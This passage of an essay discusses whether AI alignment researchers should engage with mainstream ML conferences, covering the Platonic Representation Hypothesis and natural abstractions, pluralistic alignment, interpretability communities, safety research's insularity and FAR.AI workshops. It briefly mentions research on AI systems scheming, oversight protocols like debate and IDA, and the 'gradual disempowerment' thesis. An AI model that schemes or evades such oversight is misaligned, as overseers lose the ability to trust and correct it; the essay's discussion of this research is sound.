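The reading, at least, is easier to delegate than it was in 2024. Before the conference, a visitor could have a language model make a shortlist from titles and abstracts, much as Silva used models to find safety papers. That would save hours, but the visitor would have to describe in advance what to look for, and it is hard to think of a description that would have picked out both a proof about watermarks and an experiment on newborn chicks.

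## Independent rediscovery and the exchange of work between the communities

Kulveit's third reason for attending depends on ML researchers not having read the forums. He has the "vague impression" that mainstream ML is one to five years behind the alignment community on conceptual research, and keeps rediscovering topics that the community has already discussed. He writes that ML papers almost never cite the earlier work. Sometimes presenting a topic as new is more convenient, but he suspects that many authors have never heard of that work. They would then be a useful control group, because thousands of hours of earlier discussion would not have influenced them.

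For this to work, the ML researchers must not have picked up the forums' ideas, even second-hand. Both groups must also be working on the same question, and their answers must be comparable. It helps if the two groups didn't learn from the same older sources, because shared sources could lead them to agree without either having discovered anything independently.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

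Kulveit's best example is *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which Huh, Cheung and colleagues presented at ICML 2024. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, its representation, and gives similar lists to inputs it treats as similar. The researchers argue that as networks get larger and better, their representations converge on one statistical model of reality, even if one network learns only from images and another only from text. They suggest this happens because few representations work well for many tasks at once, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend to learn simple solutions.

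Kulveit calls this an independent version of natural abstractions, an idea John Wentworth developed on LessWrong from about 2020. Wentworth starts from the world rather than from networks. Most details of a thing make no difference to anything far away. For example, if you know the pressure, volume and temperature of the gas in a balloon, the positions of its molecules tell you almost nothing more about the rest of the room. Wentworth hypothesizes that most of the physical world has summaries like this, that human concepts largely match them, and that many kinds of mind would learn the same ones. An AI system might then share the concepts people use to say what they want, which would make alignment easier.

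According to both the natural abstraction hypothesis and Huh and colleagues' Platonic representation hypothesis, the structure of the world leads different learners to similar representations. But natural abstractions concern which information a learner can discard, whereas Huh and colleagues' mathematical argument strictly holds only if an image or text preserves all the information about the event behind it. They also say little about alignment, beyond suggesting that larger models may hallucinate less and amplify bias less.

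Huh and colleagues probably didn't know about Wentworth's work. Their reference list has no forum posts and nothing on natural abstractions. It does include academic papers by people who work on AI safety, such as Tom Everitt and David Krueger, so they weren't completely cut off from the field.

The claimed lag is more doubtful. Huh and colleagues credit a 2021 paper for the "Anna Karenina scenario", in which all successful networks represent the world in the same way, and philosophers of science for the older view that science converges on the truth. According to the history in *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026), ML researchers were comparing the insides of separately trained networks by 2015. That was about five years before Wentworth's posts. So it seems wrong to say that ML came late to a topic from the forum. ML had its own work on the question, mostly measurements,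 and Huh and colleagues proposed a general explanation for them.

The ML answer can be checked against the measurements. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, a vision model picked the ten other images most similar to it, and a language model picked the ten other captions most similar to its caption. The score is the average share of picks the two models had in common. Better language models scored higher, but the scores only reached 0.16, or fewer than two picks in ten, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 is a lot.

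Two later papers suggest that the convergence is weaker than it looked. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that bigger networks can seem more alike for purely statistical reasons. On several common measures, networks that represent each input with more numbers score higher even when they have nothing in common. Networks with more layers also score higher, because researchers compare every pair of layers and report the best match. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly paired captions with random images, redid the whole calculation each time, and counted only agreement that this shuffling rarely produced. Most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared. Models still agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart they were.

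Koepke and colleagues then questioned how much the agreement on neighbours means. In a collection of 1,024 items, two models may match an item to the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. When the researchers expanded the collection to 15 million items, the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Given a photograph of a car, a vision model might find cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions about the same make of car. Pairs of the same kind of model, such as two vision models, kept agreeing in larger collections. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models share broad categories but not fine structure. They also found that agreement improves with stronger language models but levels off for recent ones.

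The question remains open. In *The Platonic Brain*, Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026) found that models of brain recordings resembled each other more when they decoded the recordings better, but not consistently when they were larger. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) examines whether the earlier results conflict only because researchers looked at representations differently.

These results weaken the natural abstractions hypothesis less than the Platonic version. An abstraction leaves out detail by definition, so Wentworth would roughly expect models to share categories but disagree on details. The results are still weak evidence for his hypothesis, because people took the photographs and wrote the captions, and both models could have absorbed human categories from them. For a forum reader, the measurements are probably the most useful part of this example, since they gave other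 researchers something specific to challenge within two years.

### Pluralistic alignment, debate and amplification

Kulveit's example from work on human values fits less well. He says that *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) deals with two older ideas. One is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, as far as their wishes would then agree. The other is the self-unalignment problem, which Kulveit and Rose Hadshar described in 2023. People's own goals conflict, so it is unclear what an AI aligned with even one person should do.

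Sorensen and colleagues ask how one model can serve people who disagree. It could present every reasonable answer, adopt whichever perspective a user asks for, or give each answer as often as a given population would. They found that alignment training usually made models worse at the last of these. For one version of Llama 2, the distance between its answers and those of Americans in opinion surveys rose from 0.37 to 0.53, where zero means identical answers.

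They come closest to the forum ideas when they describe a jury. Each of n jurors gives an answer a score j, and this formula combines the scores:

w = ((1/n) Σ j^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

Suppose two jurors score one answer 9 and 1, and another 4 and 4. With α = 0, the formula is a plain average, and the first answer wins by 5 to 4. As α grows, the result approaches the lowest score, on which the second answer wins by 4 to 1. The choice of α determines how much the formula protects the person who likes an answer least.

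Yudkowsky also had to combine many people's wishes, but he meant the wishes they would have after a great deal of reflection, while the jurors score answers by their current views. Each juror also gives a single score and so has to resolve any inner conflict before the calculation starts, which leaves out the self-unalignment problem entirely. Sorensen and colleagues say they aren't trying to settle exactly whom or what to align an AI with, which is the question Yudkowsky's proposal tries to answer.

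They don't cite either idea, but cite Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard, a 2018 research agenda by Jan Leike and colleagues, and papers on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. So they had read some alignment research and could have absorbed assumptions from it without seeing the posts Kulveit has in mind.

Kulveit also mentions "plenty of research on safety protocols like debate, IDA", but this doesn't work as a control because these ideas came from the alignment community and moved into mainstream ML through the people who had them. In IDA, or iterated distillation and amplification, a person answers hard questions with the help of several copies of an AI system, developers train a new system to imitate the combined result, and then they repeat the process with the better system. Paul Christiano, a leading figure in the alignment community, came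 up with IDA and co-wrote the 2018 paper that proposed debate. The debate paper that won an award at ICML 2024 builds on that proposal, and several of its authors worked at Anthropic.

Only the Platonic paper comes close to what Kulveit wants, and the two groups asked slightly different questions. A control group could still be useful for other topics, but establishing that the authors are outsiders takes work. Reference lists show only what authors chose to cite, which may be much less than they had read. At a poster, a visitor can ask them whether they know the earlier work.

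### The same complaint from language researchers

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) complain of the opposite problem. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe two communities that study the insides of language models. The older one grew out of NLP research from about 2016 and has had its own workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018. The other calls its work mechanistic interpretability. Many of its members came from outside NLP, or from outside ML, because they thought language models might threaten human survival.

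Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for work on image models, where the approach was new. When mechanistic researchers moved to language models in 2021, they entered a field that already had similar aims and methods. But until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the alignment community opposed publishing because they thought it would speed up dangerous AI. Many language researchers didn't know that the mechanistic interpretability community was growing.

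Once mechanistic papers reached conferences, language researchers objected that the papers "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing tools. One example is activation patching, which replaces part of a network's internal activity with activity from another run to see what changes. A popular guide by Neel Nanda credited it to a 2022 paper, but Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its use in neural networks to two 2020 papers.

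Researchers who don't know the older literature can also miss its warnings. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some fact, such as a word's grammatical role, from a network's internal activity. By 2019, language researchers had found that badly designed probes could seem to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. A newcomer could easily miss this because popular tutorials in mechanistic interpretability often start their history in 2021 or 2022.

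Saphra and Wiegreffe, who come from the older community, credit the newer one with making interpretability popular and say its work on language models went beyond earlier studies in places. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), mechanistic researchers answered the criticism by saying their detailed explanations gave a deeper understanding of how models behave.

Two groups found similar methods separately, which suggests that the methods are natural ones to try. It also means that people spent time redoing work. Thomas Kwa thought outsiders' interpretability papers were behind the alignment community's, and the language researchers had the opposite complaint, so probably neither community is consistently behind the other. Which one seems behind depends on the topic and on which older work a person knows.

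Researchers in one community sometimes cite work from the other. The logit lens, a way to see what a language model would predict at each layer, first appeared in a LessWrong post in 2020, and Saphra and Wiegreffe cite that post alongside academic work. It probably helped that people could use the technique immediately, since a long conceptual argument is harder to pick up and easier to overlook.

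### Insularity and the cost of writing papers

*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, looks at why so much safety research happens outside universities. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which also funds much of the research the article discusses. The article discloses this and is still critical of the field.

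One cause is money, since universities can't afford to train the most advanced models and most non-profits in the area depend on a small group of donors. Another is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is "like three years in the rest of the world" for work on the newest models. Researchers also cluster in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where colleagues are often friends or partners.

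This makes it easy to find collaborators and get quick, detailed comments on new work. But an article in Transformer argues that it also lets a few ideas dominate, reduces scrutiny and makes outsiders distrust the results. It cites a paper that compares research on scheming by AI systems with studies of language in apes, where researchers who hoped for a result overinterpreted what they saw. The article relies on interviews and examples, so it can't show how often insularity leads to mistakes. Academic review doesn't reliably solve these problems, and the article describes overworked reviewers using ChatGPT to do their reviews.

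David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote on LessWrong in 2023 that he had urged safety researchers outside universities to publish in ML venues. They gave three reasons for not doing so: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write ML papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to. Krueger replied that people they had never met might have valuable expertise, and that the researchers could learn to write papers or hire help. He concluded that funders should require work that other researchers can follow. More cynically, he added that not publishing protects researchers from competition, because anyone who wants to enter the area has to go through them.

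The main objection in the comments was that getting a paper into a conference takes a lot of time away from research. For some people, it could halve the research they do or change which questions they work on. A blog post without community jargon might reach ML researchers with far less work, and a preprint has the format of a paper without the review. One reply was that publishing mostly benefits other people, so researchers will do too little of it if they consider only their own interests. Another was that writing for reviewers exposes muddled arguments and repeated work.

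Opportunity cost is a much weaker argument against attending than against publishing. A conference takes a few days and doesn't affect which questions a researcher works on. Visitors don't need to know how to write a paper, since they can attend without one. Being busy is still a reason not to go, but a poster session takes two hours, while a paper can take months. People who say they already work with everyone they want to talk to can't know whether they would want to talk to researchers they haven't met.

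But attending conferences does less than Krueger wanted. A researcher who goes to NeurIPS every year and publishes only on the forums will learn what ML researchers are doing, but most ML researchers will still never see the forum work.

### Kulveit's two proposals

Kulveit would most like to see conference versions of forum posts that explain the limits of safety methods other people are likely to think of. This is narrower than Krueger's advice and avoids much of the work, since most posts could stay on the forum. It is also a sensible choice, because a known flaw matters most to someone about to build on the method. However, these would be conceptual papers, which conferences tend to handle badly. A preprint would take less work, and outsiders could still cite it.

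Kulveit doesn't mention that the proposal conflicts with the control-group argument. The more ML researchers read the alignment community's work, the less their own work shows about what people would find without it. Sharing the work still seems worthwhile, because few of Kulveit's examples worked as controls anyway, and it is more useful to stop people from repeating a known mistake than to watch them make it.

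ICML has since accepted a version of Kulveit's own conceptual paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*, for its 2025 position-paper track. In the paper, first released in January 2025, he, Krueger and four others argue that people could gradually lose their influence over society as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, even if no AI system ever seizes power. Its acceptance shows that this kind of argument can get into a conference, although it was a new paper rather than a rewritten forum post.

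Kulveit also proposes distillations of ML research that matters for safety but isn't labeled as safety research. A summary takes hours rather than months, and he expected that forum readers would upvote a post about any of his five papers. Choosing the papers is the hard part, because someone has to know what forum readers care about and notice that an experiment on newborn chicks might interest them. ACS's offer to pay for travel makes sense because a writer who has asked the authors questions is less likely to repeat a paper's mistakes. None of the 13 comments on the post takes up the offer.

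### Workshops beside the conferences

FAR.AI, a safety non-profit, runs a series of meetings where ML researchers from companies, universities and governments discuss the risks of advanced AI. According to FAR.AI's *Alignment Workshop*, 80 researchers attended the first one, in San Francisco in February 2023. FAR.AI has since held several alongside big ML conferences, including one in Vienna on 21 July 2024, two days before the main sessions of ICML, and one in San Diego just before NeurIPS 2025. The San Diego speakers included the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and research leads from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

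These workshops probably connect the communities, but mainly through ML researchers who are already curious about alignment. Participants must fill in a form to express interest, whereas anyone with a conference ticket can walk up to a poster. The participants are also a poor control group because they come to hear about alignment.

Researchers may also attend a separate event instead of the conference. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that BlackboxNLP struggled to attract mechanistic researchers, who preferred ML venues and new workshops of their own. FAR.AI's timing at least made it easy to attend both, since someone in Vienna for the workshop only had to stay two more days to see the posters.
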